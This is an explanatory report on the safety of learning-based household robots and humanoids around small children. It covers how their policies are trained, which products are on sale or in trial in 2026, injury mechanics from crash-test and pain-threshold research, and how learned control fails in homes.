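# Learning-based robots in homes with small children: safety, acceptance and timing

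## What home robots that learn are and what they can do today

A learning-based home robot handles household objects, such as laundry, dishes or toys, using a program that its makers trained on recorded examples instead of writing it rule by rule. Engineers call this program a policy. It takes in what the robot senses at a given moment and outputs the robot's next movement. Some of these robots are humanoids, which have a roughly human shape, usually with two legs that need constant active balancing. Others roll on wheels. Companies began taking household orders for them in late 2025, and the first few began operating in private homes during 2026. A robot with the reach and strength to do housework can also hurt someone, and many of the homes with the most housework have small children (here, children from crawling age to about the start of school).

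### From fixed routines to a learned policy

The robot most households know is the vacuum cleaner. It follows routines that engineers wrote, such as covering the floor in strips, turning at obstacles and returning to the dock when the battery runs low. Newer models build maps and recognise objects with trained camera software, and some respond to speech. Davis (2026), in *Matic’s Robot Vacuum Will See (and Hear) You Now*, tried one that accepts a sentence asking it to vacuum a rug in one room and then mop the floor in another. Google's Gemini model, running on remote servers, turns the sentence into a cleaning job. But the robot can still do only a few jobs, and it has no arm to do anything else, so an engineer can work out how each routine could harm a baby lying on the carpet.

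Nobody can draw up such a list for a robot with arms and a learned policy. Suppose someone stands a humanoid in front of an open dishwasher and says "put away the dishes". Software first turns the speech into text, and in some designs a language model breaks the request into smaller steps, such as "pick up the blue mug". Meanwhile, cameras supply images. NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, has two cameras that each deliver 90 images a second, according to the company's product page, *NEO*. A neural network cuts each image into patches and converts every patch, and every piece of the instruction, into a list of numbers. It combines these lists, which links the word "mug" to the patches that show the mug, and computes a short run of target positions for the robot's joints, often covering a second or less. NEO has 75 separately moving axes, 44 of them in its hands, so describing its position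 at any instant takes many numbers. Many times a second, conventional control software compares each target with the joint's measured position and sets the motor current to close the gap. On a legged robot, balancing software adds its own corrections. The cycle repeats with new images until the mug is on the shelf.

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Figure, a maker of humanoids, uses one called Helix in its Figure 03 robot and describes the approach as "pixels-to-action learning". The robot has extra cameras in its palms for when a cupboard door blocks the view from its head, and fingertip sensors that can detect a force of three grams. The model has no code written specifically for mugs, shelves or toddlers, so how the robot behaves around them depends on its training.

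### Where the training data come from

Much of that training is imitation. A demonstration is a recording of many successive moments, each with the camera images and other readings $o$, the instruction $\ell$, and the movement $a$ that the demonstrator made next. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers $\theta$ so that the policy gives the demonstrated movements as high a probability as possible. In symbols, it minimises

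$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i, \ell_i)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to movement $a$, and the sum runs over all the recorded moments. The formula has no term for harm. If the demonstrators stopped whenever a child came near, the policy may pick up the habit of stopping. If no child came near during the recordings, there was no such habit to copy, and the makers must get the right behaviour into the robot some other way.

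Companies collect demonstrations in different ways. The most direct is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, often with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. Each session records the robot's camera images together with its joint movements, the pairing that training needs. Teleoperation is slow, because each hour of data takes an hour of a robot's time and an hour of a person's. Sacra's *Sunday Trains Memo Without Teleoperation* reports that 1X trains its model, Redwood, on a mixture of teleoperated and autonomous sessions. The startup Sunday, which makes a wheeled robot called Memo, uses a method that takes a person's time but not a robot's. People do chores in their own homes while wearing a sensor glove shaped like the robot's three-fingered hand. Sacra estimates that this has produced about 10 million recorded movements, and that human motion is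 converted to robot motion with roughly 90% accuracy. Figure is gathering video of people in residential buildings, which costs even less per hour but contains no joint positions.

Sunday adds a second stage of training, in which Memo, having learned the basic motions from people, practises by itself on the company's test rigs and corrects its errors. IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026) reported this when Sunday released its current model, ACT-2, in July. Sunday wanted the robot to work in unfamiliar homes without retraining. Earlier policies often failed at this. For example, a robot that had learned to fold jeans might be unable to fold a scarf.

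Teleoperation also serves as a stopgap. When the policy cannot do a chore, a person can do it through the robot, and the company gets another demonstration for training. Touretzky (2025), in *first humanoid home robot*, called 1X's remote operators an interim strategy until the company has enough data for real autonomy. 1X's FAQ, cited in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, confirms that the company uses data from "real world tasks" to improve the robot's abilities and safety. Remote operation also makes safety records harder to interpret, because a month without accidents is then mostly evidence about the operator and gives a parent little evidence of how safely the policy works alone.

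### What is on sale or in trial in late 2026

Videos are a poor guide to what these robots can do. Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at Berkeley, points out that a viewer cannot tell whether the maker sped up the clip, hid a human operator or arranged the room so that the robot would succeed once. Tony Zhao, Sunday's chief executive, makes a similar complaint about his own industry. He wants companies to state which tasks a robot can do, under what conditions, and with how much extra training or human help in a new place. Current products differ a great deal on these points.

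Tau Robotics began sending humanoids to clean homes in San Francisco in July 2026, according to ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). It charges $30 an hour and accepts only selected applicants. The pilot is open to 1,000 households and each robot costs $50,000 to make, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. The company may have cleaned far fewer than 1,000 homes so far. By early December it was also taking customers in Los Angeles.

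These robots rely on remote operators. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) describes visits of one to three hours, usually with two robots. Each robot has an operator who chooses when to let it do a task by itself and when to steer it. Alex Koch, Tau's chief executive, says this is because today's AI cannot fully control a humanoid. He says that vacuuming works pretty well and that wiping a counter is doable, but Goldberg doubts that the robots can do anything close to a useful job of cleaning a house. If $30 covers both robots, it leaves $15 an hour for each operator before the cost of the machines, so Tau is probably spending more than it earns from cleaning in order to gain experience and data.

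Sunday's trial was much smaller and came much closer to autonomy. In the autumn of 2026, the company placed Memo in 20 homes from its waiting list, all new to the robot. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that over several weeks Memo did 121 laundry-folding tasks, about six per home, and folded 1,860 garments. It worked without remote operation for 99.8% of the task time, and its hardware never broke down. The trial was a beta test in which households gave feedback, and Memo was not yet on general sale.

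The 99.8% is a share of time. For safety, the number of interventions (times a person must take over from, correct or stop the robot) matters at least as much. Sunday's interventions lasted under three minutes on average. If each garment took two minutes (an assumption; some folding robots need several), the trial involved 62 hours of folding. Interventions took up 0.2% of that, or about seven and a half minutes, so there were at least three, which is very few for that much folding.

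The result also covers only one chore. Folding is hard for a robot because cloth changes shape with every touch, and DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, counts folding a single towel among the trickiest tasks robots have faced. But folding poses little risk to the robot's surroundings. 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服* (2026) reports the roboticist Ayanna Howard's remark that a dropped garment usually does no damage, and notes that a folding robot can stay in one spot while people bring it the clothes. Sunday is also training Memo to vacuum, make coffee and tidy up toys. Those chores would take it across the floor where children play, and folding 1,860 garments is weak evidence of how it would behave there.

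NEO is the best-known home humanoid and the one whose status is hardest to determine. It is 5 feet 6 inches (168 cm) tall, weighs 66 pounds (30 kg) and can carry 55 pounds (25 kg). Its maker, 1X, opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month, with a $200 deposit, and promised the first deliveries in 2026. *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025) lists what the robot was meant to do from the first day: open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights. 1X calls this "basic autonomy". For anything harder, the owner books Scheduled Expert Mode, in which a 1X employee supervises or guides the robot remotely at an agreed time. Owners can also pilot it themselves from anywhere with an app and a headset.

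It is uncertain how much NEO does alone. Merritt (2025) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that it did none of the tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it at its launch, and that it sometimes falls over. That test is more than a year old, a long time in this field, and 1X has since given the robot new hands with a sense of touch. But in July, Vargas (2026) still saw reliable autonomy as the missing part in *Home robots can already walk*.

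Accounts of NEO deliveries conflict. Contrary Research's *1X*, a profile written for investors, describes the company as starting "initial consumer deployments". But on November 3, 2026, Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" and repeated the chief executive's promise that it would be in homes by the end of the year. They could both be right if the first deployments went to employees or a few early testers. It is safer to assume that few ordinary buyers, if any, had a NEO at home by early November.

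Weave Robotics opened preorders in July for Isaac 1, a robot that does not walk on two legs and is meant to sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms. It costs $7,999 or $449 a month, and the company expected to deliver the first ones later in the year, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026). Figure presents Figure 03 as a robot for the home, with washable textile covers and foam over the places that could pinch, but its launch announcement gives no price or delivery date for households. Tesla has put off customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid to late 2027, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026).

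### Children in the home

Robot vacuum manuals have long included rules about children. One manual on manuals.online allows use from the age of eight under a parent's supervision, and requires the household to keep children at a safe distance while the robot is running and never to set a child on top of it. By contrast, neither the specification that 1X publishes for its new robot, NEO, nor Figure's announcement of Figure 03 contains a minimum age, a required distance or any other instruction about children, although a manual or contract might. 1X emphasises NEO's soft body, covered joints, low-energy motors and head-injury figure. It also lets owners mark "no-go" zones that the robot will not enter. 1X offers these as a privacy feature, but a parent could use one to keep NEO out of a nursery, though it would not keep the robot away from a child elsewhere in the home.

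Families can easily follow the vacuum maker's rule with an appliance that can run while the children are asleep or out. The rule is much harder to follow with a robot bought to help during the busiest hours of the day. The industry recognized this difficulty early. When 1X presented an earlier version of NEO, The Robot Report observed that working around consumers, children and pets is different from working around trained staff in a factory.

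Small children differ from factory staff in ways that matter to a robot's designers. A typical two-year-old is about 87 cm tall and weighs about 12 kg, so NEO is nearly twice as tall and two and a half times as heavy. A child of that height can be hidden behind a laundry basket in the robot's arms, with their face near the level of its hands. Toddlers also move suddenly, and they will want to touch a large moving object with glowing ears. Warning labels don't protect them, and spoken warnings help only a little. An adult who buys a robot accepts whatever danger it brings, both for themselves and for the child, who has not agreed to it.

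Four terms help separate the questions about that danger. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a moving arm or a hot drink the robot is carrying. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The hot drink is a hazard in every home, but the risk is much smaller if the robot carries it only after the children's bedtime. Engineers sometimes multiply probability and severity into a single expected harm, which is convenient but can treat a thousand bruises as equal to one fractured skull, a ranking few parents would accept.

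Risk tolerance is how much risk a person or a society will bear for a given benefit. Acceptance is willingness to have the robot and keep using it, which people state in surveys or show by what they do. The two often go together, but a family may accept a robot whose risk nobody has yet measured, or return a fairly safe one because it frightened the baby.

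## How a robot can injure a small child

A household robot can hit a child, knock the child over, fall on the child, trap a finger, or drop something hard, hot or sharp. Too few humanoids work in homes for injury records to show which of these is most common. The nearest substitute is *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026), which collects 126 hazardous events involving humanoids and sorts them into twelve "accident modes". The most common mode is a fall onto a person (18 events), followed by a blow from an arm or the torso (15). Others include crushing or pinching during a handover (12), dropped objects (11), contact with a swinging leg (10) and harm from a tool (9). Some modes describe a cause more than an injury, such as a movement that follows a perception error (13) or a fault in control or power (7).

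These counts are a poor guide to the odds in a home. Wen drew the 126 events from 48 research papers, 15 demonstration reports and 63 online videos, apparently one from each. The robots were doing industrial tasks, and people are more likely to film and upload a spectacular fall than a pinched finger. The finding about warning signs probably does apply to homes. In about 73% of the events, two or more signs, such as a slipping foot and a swinging torso, overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, which would leave a parent on the other side of the kitchen very little time to act.

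A small child's build makes several of these events worse. The *Safety of Children at Home Guide* (2022) points out that young children have large heads for their bodies, which makes them less stable and more likely to fall, and that their skin is delicate.

### Impact and the Head Injury Criterion

Engineers usually judge a blow to the head by the Head Injury Criterion (HIC). They record the acceleration of a dummy's head during the impact and compute

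$$\mathrm{HIC} = \max_{t_1,\,t_2}\left\{(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}\right\}$$

Here $a(t)$ is the acceleration of the head's centre of gravity at time $t$, in multiples of $g$ (9.81 m/s²), and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the start and end of a time window, in seconds. The term in square brackets is the average acceleration within that window. The software calculates HIC for every window up to a maximum length, 15 milliseconds in the common version, and keeps the highest result. Because of the power of 2.5, doubling the acceleration multiplies HIC by about 5.7, while doubling the duration only doubles it. A steady 50 g for 15 milliseconds gives a HIC of about 265, and 100 g for the same time gives 1,500.

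The HIC formula is based on the Wayne State Tolerance Curve, which relates the strength and duration of a head's acceleration to the onset of concussion. Gadd built an index on that curve in 1966, and Versace modified it into HIC in 1971, according to *Assessment System for Child Head Injury from Falls Based on Neural Network*. HIC counts only straight-line acceleration. Twisting of the head is also closely related to brain injury, according to *Impact of Vehicle Steering Strategy on the Severity of Pedestrian Head Injury*, but criteria that include it have not yet moved from research into safety standards.

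Engineers use the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) to turn a HIC value into a chance of harm. On this scale, a level 1 injury is minor, level 2 is moderate and level 3 is serious. "AIS3+" means level 3 or worse.

The most relevant measurements come from Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*. At a Swiss car-crash facility, they drove a wheeled mobility device along a rail into a child dummy and an adult dummy. The device weighed 60 kg by itself, like a delivery or cleaning robot, and 133 kg with an adult dummy riding on it. It struck with a flat nylon plate on its front. The child dummy weighed 15 kg, stood about a metre tall and represented a child of three to five. The adult dummy weighed 81.5 kg. The heavier device hit the child dummy ten times, on the head, chest and lower legs, and the lighter one hit it four times, all on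 the chest. The adult dummy took five impacts, all on the lower legs, where a low robot would strike an adult.

| Speed | Child's head (HIC) | Child's chest: chance of serious injury | Adult's shin: chance of fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 10 | no significant risk | 7.7% |
| 1.5 m/s | 44 | no significant risk | 14.9% |
| 3.1 m/s | 549 | 32% (60 kg), 51% (133 kg) | 33.2% |

Roughly tripling the impact speed multiplied the head injury criterion (HIC) by 55. According to Paez-Granados and Billard, a HIC of 549 corresponds to a 14% chance of serious head injury. The same impact pulled on the neck with a force of up to 1.44 kilonewtons, which corresponds to a 20% chance of serious neck injury. At 3.1 m/s, the heavier device pushed the chest in by 27.6 mm and the lighter one by 23.4 mm.

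The percentages are less certain than the raw readings. Researchers have too little data on real injuries to agree on probability curves for children, so Paez-Granados and Billard scaled adult curves. They also warn that a blow to the chest can damage a child's organs without breaking a rib, and that no one can yet estimate that risk from how far the chest compresses.

Collisions with humanoids at home can reach similar speeds. NEO's listed walking speed is 1.4 m/s, close to the middle test speed. If a child runs towards it at 1.5 m/s, they collide at 2.9 m/s, nearly the highest test speed.

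It might seem that NEO, at 30 kg, would do much less damage than a 133 kg device. For a blow to the head, the weight makes surprisingly little difference. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the usual model, in which two masses collide with a spring between them. The energy that goes into compressing the spring, which stands for the person's tissue, is

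$$\Delta K = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v^2$$

where $v$ is the closing speed and $m_R$ and $m_H$ are the effective masses of the robot and the person. Effective mass is the mass that actually takes part in the collision at the point of contact. For a hand it is a fraction of the robot's weight, and for a head that can move freely it is roughly the weight of the head. The child dummy's head weighs 2.7 kg. With that value, the fraction in the formula comes to 2.4 kg for a 20 kg robot and 2.7 kg for a 200 kg robot, so the heavier machine adds only about a tenth more energy. The light head simply moves out of the way. Paez-Granados and Billard found the same levelling-off in their simulations, where risk fell substantially only for robots lighter than 10 kg.

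### Can a robot moving at 0.15 m/s cause a concussion?

Paez-Granados and Billard also report from those simulations that a head impact would cause a concussion in children under 18 kg even with the vehicle moving at 0.15 m/s. This seems to conflict with the mild low-speed readings from the dummy, whose head registered a HIC of only 10 at 1.0 m/s, nearly seven times that speed.

The definition of speed probably explains much of the gap. According to a figure caption in the paper, the simulated speeds assume a pedestrian moving at 1.5 m/s, which would make the closing speed 1.65 m/s. This reading also explains an apparent inconsistency in the skull fracture threshold. Paez-Granados and Billard put the 5% threshold at a relative speed of 1.41 m/s, but the dummy's HIC at 1.5 m/s was only 44. If 1.41 m/s is instead the robot's own speed, adding the pedestrian's 1.5 m/s gives a closing speed of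 2.9 m/s. Interpolating between the measurements gives a HIC of about 440 at that speed, close to the 500 they treat as the 5% mark.

The two results also concern different injuries. A concussion can be much milder than an AIS3 injury, and the researchers judged it by peak acceleration and peak force instead of HIC. A hard surface can produce a high peak so brief that HIC hardly rises.

The 0.15 m/s figure comes from a model, and nobody has tested it against real concussions. The model would predict almost the same injury if a toddler ran headfirst into a stationary object as hard as nylon, so the figure is better evidence against hard surfaces than against slow robots. It is also a good reason not to treat a low HIC as proof that a child's brain is unharmed.

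### Falls after a push

For a robot that moves at household speeds, knocking a child over may be more dangerous than the blow itself. Paez-Granados and Billard let the dummies fall onto a concrete floor after each collision. In 7 of the 14 child trials, the head hit the ground hard enough to give a better than even chance of serious injury, compared with one of the three adult trials. In the paper's combined tally for children and adults, which does not exactly match these counts, the fall could cause a serious head injury in 70% of cases at low speed and 66% at high speed. Slower collisions did not produce gentler falls because, once a child has lost balance, most of the speed at which the head reaches the floor comes from gravity. In 18% of cases, the dummy folded and landed on its shoulders first, which kept the head injury criterion (HIC) below 500.

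These tests probably overstate the danger of any one push. A dummy can't step back or put out its hands, and most homes have softer floors than concrete. Toddlers also fall many times a day, usually without serious harm. Paez-Granados and Billard acknowledge that they cannot tell from their tests how often a collision would make a real child fall. But a robot that bumps into a toddler from behind, without warning, gives the child much less chance to recover.

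The benchmark of 500 is also open to question. Paez-Granados and Billard cite it as the acceptable level for cars and playgrounds. Inspectors test a playground surface by dropping an instrumented metal headform on it. In *Improved safety standards are needed to better protect younger children at playgrounds*, Li and Kleiven (2018) argue that the existing standards protect younger children too little.

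### A humanoid falling on a child

A humanoid robot can fall on a child, as large televisions and heavy furniture do. These objects tip over and badly injure thousands of young children in the United States each year, and kill some of them, according to Hawaii Pacific Health. Often the child was climbing on the object or pulling up on it. A humanoid can fall even when no one is touching it, and an emergency stop that cuts its power can make it fall.

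Consider a 30 kg humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.85 m above the floor. Standing upright, it has a potential energy of

$$E = mgh = 30 \times 9.81 \times 0.85 \approx 250\ \text{J}$$

relative to the floor. This is about what a 12 kg toddler would have at a height of 2.1 m, but the child standing in the way would not absorb it all. Suppose that the robot tips over stiffly, like a pole 1.68 m long, and that an 87 cm child is standing one metre from its feet. The robot reaches the child's head after tilting about 49 degrees. By then its centre of mass has dropped only 29 cm, which has released 86 J. The part that hits the head is moving at 3.3 m/s, slightly faster than the device in the worst crash test, with an effective mass of 16 kg.

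The collision formula then gives the energy that goes into the first blow. If only the child's 2.7 kg head moves, this is about 12 J. A blow from above also presses the head down onto the neck and body, and if the child's whole 12 kg moved as one, it would be about 37 J. The rest stays in the robot's motion. The first blow therefore takes between 5% and 15% of the original 250 J, which is still enough to be dangerous if the robot's surface is hard.

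The second stage of the accident could be worse. The robot keeps falling, and the child may already be on the floor beneath it. A body against the floor cannot recoil, so a much larger share of the remaining energy goes into compressing the child and the robot's padding and frame, divided according to which is softest. Afterwards, the robot's weight of about 290 newtons rests on the child, the floor or both until the robot gets up or someone lifts it. A real humanoid may buckle at the knees or put out an arm, and either could reduce the blow or move it somewhere else.

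### Trapped fingers and the limits on contact force

A robot can also injure a child slowly, by squeezing. NEO can catch a finger between its hand and a drawer that it is closing, or under its foot, although 1X calls its surface entirely pinch-proof because its joints are covered. The *Safety Warning* for temi, a wheeled home robot, tells people to keep fingers and hair away from the robot's neck and wheels and requires constant adult supervision for children under 13.

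ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, sets numerical limits for squeezing and light bumps, based largely on measurements of pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, steadily raising the force until it began to hurt. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises the results for the German accident insurers who paid for the work. The median threshold was 15 newtons at the chewing muscle, roughly the weight of a 1.5 kg bag. At the pad of the index finger it was 58 newtons, but a tenth of the participants felt pain at 35 newtons or less and another tenth only at 102 newtons or more.

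Engineers need a speed limit, because a robot cannot know in advance how hard it will hit someone. Zanella and colleagues show how the specification gets from force to speed. It treats the tissue as a spring of stiffness $k$, which stores an energy of $F_{\max}^2/2k$ when the force reaches the pain limit $F_{\max}$. Setting this equal to the collision energy gives the highest permissible speed:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\,\mu}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

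The specification allows at least twice the force for contacts shorter than half a second, because tissue tolerates brief loads better. If the body part cannot recoil, as when a hand is against a wall, $\mu$ rises to the robot's full effective mass and the allowed speed falls.

None of the numbers in this formula come from small children. Small children would be difficult to test because the method requires them to report the exact moment when pressure becomes painful. *Current Evidence for Biological Biomarkers and Mechanisms Underlying Acute to Chronic Pain* cites a study by Blankenburg and colleagues that found this kind of sensory testing feasible only in children over five. A later study of robot contact, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*, again recruited only adults, aged 19 to 59. DGUV warns against applying the Mainz results to people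 who are ill.

Scaling the formula to a child's weight can give the wrong answer. For a blow to the leg of a standing adult, the specification uses the whole body weight, 75 kg. If the robot's effective mass is 15 kg, then $\mu$ is 12.5 kg. For a 12 kg toddler, with the same pain limit and stiffness, $\mu$ drops to 6.7 kg and the permissible speed rises by 37%, because a lighter person recoils more easily. In a living room, that recoil is the start of a fall onto the floor, and the formula leaves out the fall.

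A robot hand that would brush an adult's thigh may hit a toddler's face, where people feel pain at much lower forces. The same force also puts more pressure on a smaller fingertip. The adult limits still have some value because they are well below the levels that injure adults. The Mainz researchers caused only 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements. A robot that stayed within those limits would probably not break a toddler's bones by contact alone, but nobody has measured the margin of safety.

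### Dropped, hot and sharp objects

Limits for blunt contact do not cover edges. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,080 tests in which a right-angled metal edge, a wedge or a thin metal sheet struck pigs' feet, used in place of human hands. The blows were angled, at 1 to 2 m/s, and the feet were free to swing away. Cuts or abrasions began at 0.78 J for the edge, 1.10 J for the sheet and 2.68 J for the wedge. A robot hand with an effective mass of 2 kg has 1 J of kinetic energy at 1 m/s, which is above the threshold for the edge. The angled blows needed more than twice as much energy to cause injury as straight-on blows in earlier tests. Kirschner and colleagues do not expect human skin to tolerate more than pig skin, and a kitchen knife is far sharper than any of the metal shapes they tested.

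A robot can injure a child by dropping something, even if the robot is still. If a 1 kg pan slips from a gripper 1.4 m above the floor, it falls about half a metre before hitting the head of a two-year-old standing below, at 3.2 m/s and with 5 J of energy. NEO's arms can each handle 18 pounds (8 kg), so the robot could drop much heavier things.

A robot carrying a hot drink can burn a child with hardly any force, because a slight tilt of the cup is enough to cause a spill. Tap water above 49 °C can scald a child in seconds, Hawaii Pacific Health warns, and tea is much hotter. *Kitchen Safety*, written for families by American paediatricians, tells adults who are walking with hot liquid to make sure they know where the child is, so that they don't trip. A robot would also need to keep track of the child, even while a pot blocks its view of the floor. temi's maker avoids the problem by telling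 owners never to put hot drinks on the robot's tray.

### Soft coverings and light arms

Padding makes an impact last longer, which lowers the peak force. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, tested a material that is soft when it bends slowly and stiffens under a sudden blow. They dropped a 5 kg weight from one metre onto a force sensor. A 6 mm layer reduced the peak force by 70%, and a 12 mm layer by 87%. They then fitted the material to a 42 kg humanoid. When the robot fell, the padding reduced the peak pressure on the floor by about 42%. When its arm struck a punching bag, the padding reduced the peak pressure on the bag by 59%, from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals.

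These are large improvements, but the padded arm's peak pressure was still too high for a cheek. In the Mainz study, pain at the chewing muscle began at a median pressure of 0.66 megapascals. Even if that threshold is doubled, as the industrial limits allow for brief contact, the arm's peak pressure was about six times too high. The comparison is rough because a punching bag differs from a face and an arm can strike at different speeds. Wang and colleagues mostly tested whether the robot would survive its falls, and they used no child dummy.

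Simulations by Paez-Granados and Billard suggest that padding can do a lot to protect a child's head. In their model, replacing hard plastic with rubber cut peak acceleration by up to 82% and HIC by up to 93%. Stiff carbon fibre raised the injury level by about 15% compared with nylon. Padding helps less when the robot knocks a child over, because the robot still transfers much of the same momentum. It also doesn't protect the child from a hard pan in the robot's hand.

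The other approach is to make the moving parts lighter. Gears are a large part of the problem because they multiply the motor's inertia at the joint. If a motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, its rotor resists a push there as though it had 10,000 times its actual inertia. Low-inertia drives avoid most of that resistance, so a child's head can push the arm back more easily. In the collision formula, cutting an arm's effective mass from 4 kg to 1 kg reduces the energy of a blow to a 2.7 kg head by 55%, but doubling the arm's speed would more than cancel that reduction. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that a robot that looks soft and yielding can still do harm if it moves fast or concentrates force on a small area.

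### What NEO's head-injury figure establishes

1X lists a HIC below 250 for NEO. If the company measured this in a realistic impact, it is a good sign, because 250 is half the benchmark for children's heads. On the crash-test rig, which has a hard nylon plate, an impact at roughly 2.5 m/s would produce a HIC of 250. NEO walks more slowly than that and has a soft body, so the figure is believable for a robot walking into a child who is standing still.

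But 1X does not say on its product page how fast the impact was, which part of NEO made contact, or whether the head was an adult's or a child's. This last detail matters because a child's lighter head would accelerate more from the same blow. A wall behind the head or a saucepan in the robot's hand would also change the result.

NEO's hands have a listed speed of 8.0 m/s. At that speed, a hand with an effective mass of half a kilogram would put about 13 J into a child's head, as much as the 133 kg device did at 3.1 m/s. At one kilogram, it would be 23 J. Equal energy does not mean equal HIC, because HIC also depends on how long the contact lasts, and a light hand pushes only briefly. Soft hands would lower HIC further, and 1X may well limit arm speed near people. But without the hand's effective mass and the speed that the software permits around a child, nobody outside the company can tell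 whether "below 250" includes a fast swing of the arm.

HIC also does not measure neck or chest injuries, trapped fingers or scalds, and a reading from the robot's first contact with a child does not cover the child's head hitting the floor afterwards. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that any safety claim name the intended users, the task, the surroundings and the kinds of contact it allows. For NEO, that would mean separate child-dummy results for a walking collision, an arm strike at the highest permitted speed and the robot falling onto a child on the floor.

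## How learned control fails in a home and what can catch the failure

Soft coverings and light arms limit how badly a robot's faulty movement can injure a child. The learned policy can still produce such a movement after weeks of good performance, even if no motor or camera has failed.

### Why a policy that works in tests can fail at home

Training reduces a policy's error on average over the situations in its recordings. Let $p_{\text{train}}(o)$ be the share of recorded moments that show situation $o$, and let $e(o)$ be the size of the policy's error there. Training makes this sum small:

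$$E_{\text{train}} = \sum_o p_{\text{train}}(o)\,e(o)$$

The error a family experiences is the same sum with different weights, which depend on its own rooms, belongings and children. Distribution shift is the engineering term for this difference between the situations in training and those in use. A toddler sitting on an open dishwasher door may have a weight of zero in training, so the error there can be very large without raising $E_{\text{train}}$. The network will still output a movement, with no indication that it is a guess.

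A policy also causes some of the shift itself. If the robot's hand ends up two centimetres to the left of a mug, its next movement is more likely to be wrong as well. Demonstrators seldom miss by that much, so few recordings show how to recover. Suppose the policy has a probability $\varepsilon$ of leaving familiar situations at each step and, in the worst case, then gets every remaining step wrong. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, that is 50 wrong steps. A policy that recovered from each mistake immediately would average 0.1, and real policies fall somewhere in between.

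Long chores make this worse. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) divides 100 simulated chores into 1,120 stages of about half a minute each, or about 11 per chore. A robot that succeeds at 92% of stages would finish an 11-stage chore only 40% of the time, while one that succeeds at 99% would finish it 90% of the time. Earlier stages can also affect later ones. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives the example of a robot that recovers from a failed grasp but then holds the object at an angle that prevents the robot from placing it later.

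Memory is another weak point. A closed fridge looks the same before and after the robot has put the milk away, but the robot's next movement should be different. The policy that He and colleagues trained receives the current images and two earlier sets, which together span two seconds. A separate program estimates how far the chore has progressed. If that estimate is wrong, the robot may skilfully carry out the wrong step.

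Remedies that work in one test may not help in another. In *What Actually Matters?*, Hammele, Huber and colleagues (2026) used all 100 chores to test previously proposed ways of running a policy and collecting its data, and found that the benefits carried over unevenly.

### Three ways to lose protection

In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, an October 2026 paper from Berkeley, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues aim for a robot that keeps to its safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, including when it cannot do what someone asked. They call this open-world safety and describe three ways it can fail.

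Learned control can fail by misreading the situation. Suppose someone asks the robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has looped around the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The robot may have handled many lamps and pitchers, and its arm may stay well clear of the glass, but when it lifts the lamp, the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. A program that checks only for collisions would approve the movement, because the danger lies in how two familiar objects are connected.

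The robot can also rely on an outdated record of what it did earlier. In another example, it wipes up paint with a dark cloth, and someone interrupts it while it rinses the cloth. Later, someone asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so a camera cannot show whether paint remains, and a task record that lists the cloth as "cleaned" may be wrong. Tsai and colleagues want the restriction on the cloth to stay until the robot has evidence that this particular cloth is clean.

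Finally, the robot can detect a danger too late to respond safely. A stop that works with an empty container throws water from a full one at the person who stepped in front of the robot. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment with a fixed robot arm carrying water. When the controller ignored the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. Accounting for the liquid reduced the tilt to 5.3 degrees but lengthened the stop to 0.87 seconds.

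The paper reports no new experiments and its household scenes are hypothetical, so it cannot show how often each failure would occur. But the scenes are ordinary enough to apply to a family.

Suppose a father asks a robot to bring two mugs of tea to the living room while his daughter naps. The robot puts the first mug in the middle of the coffee table, on a cloth that hangs over the side, and records the delivery as complete. While it is fetching the second mug, the girl wakes up and walks in. She can pull the cloth and bring the hot tea down on herself, although the robot's arm is nowhere near her. To prevent this, the robot's software would have to identify the combination of child, cloth and mug as a hazard, even though it has already recorded the delivery as complete.

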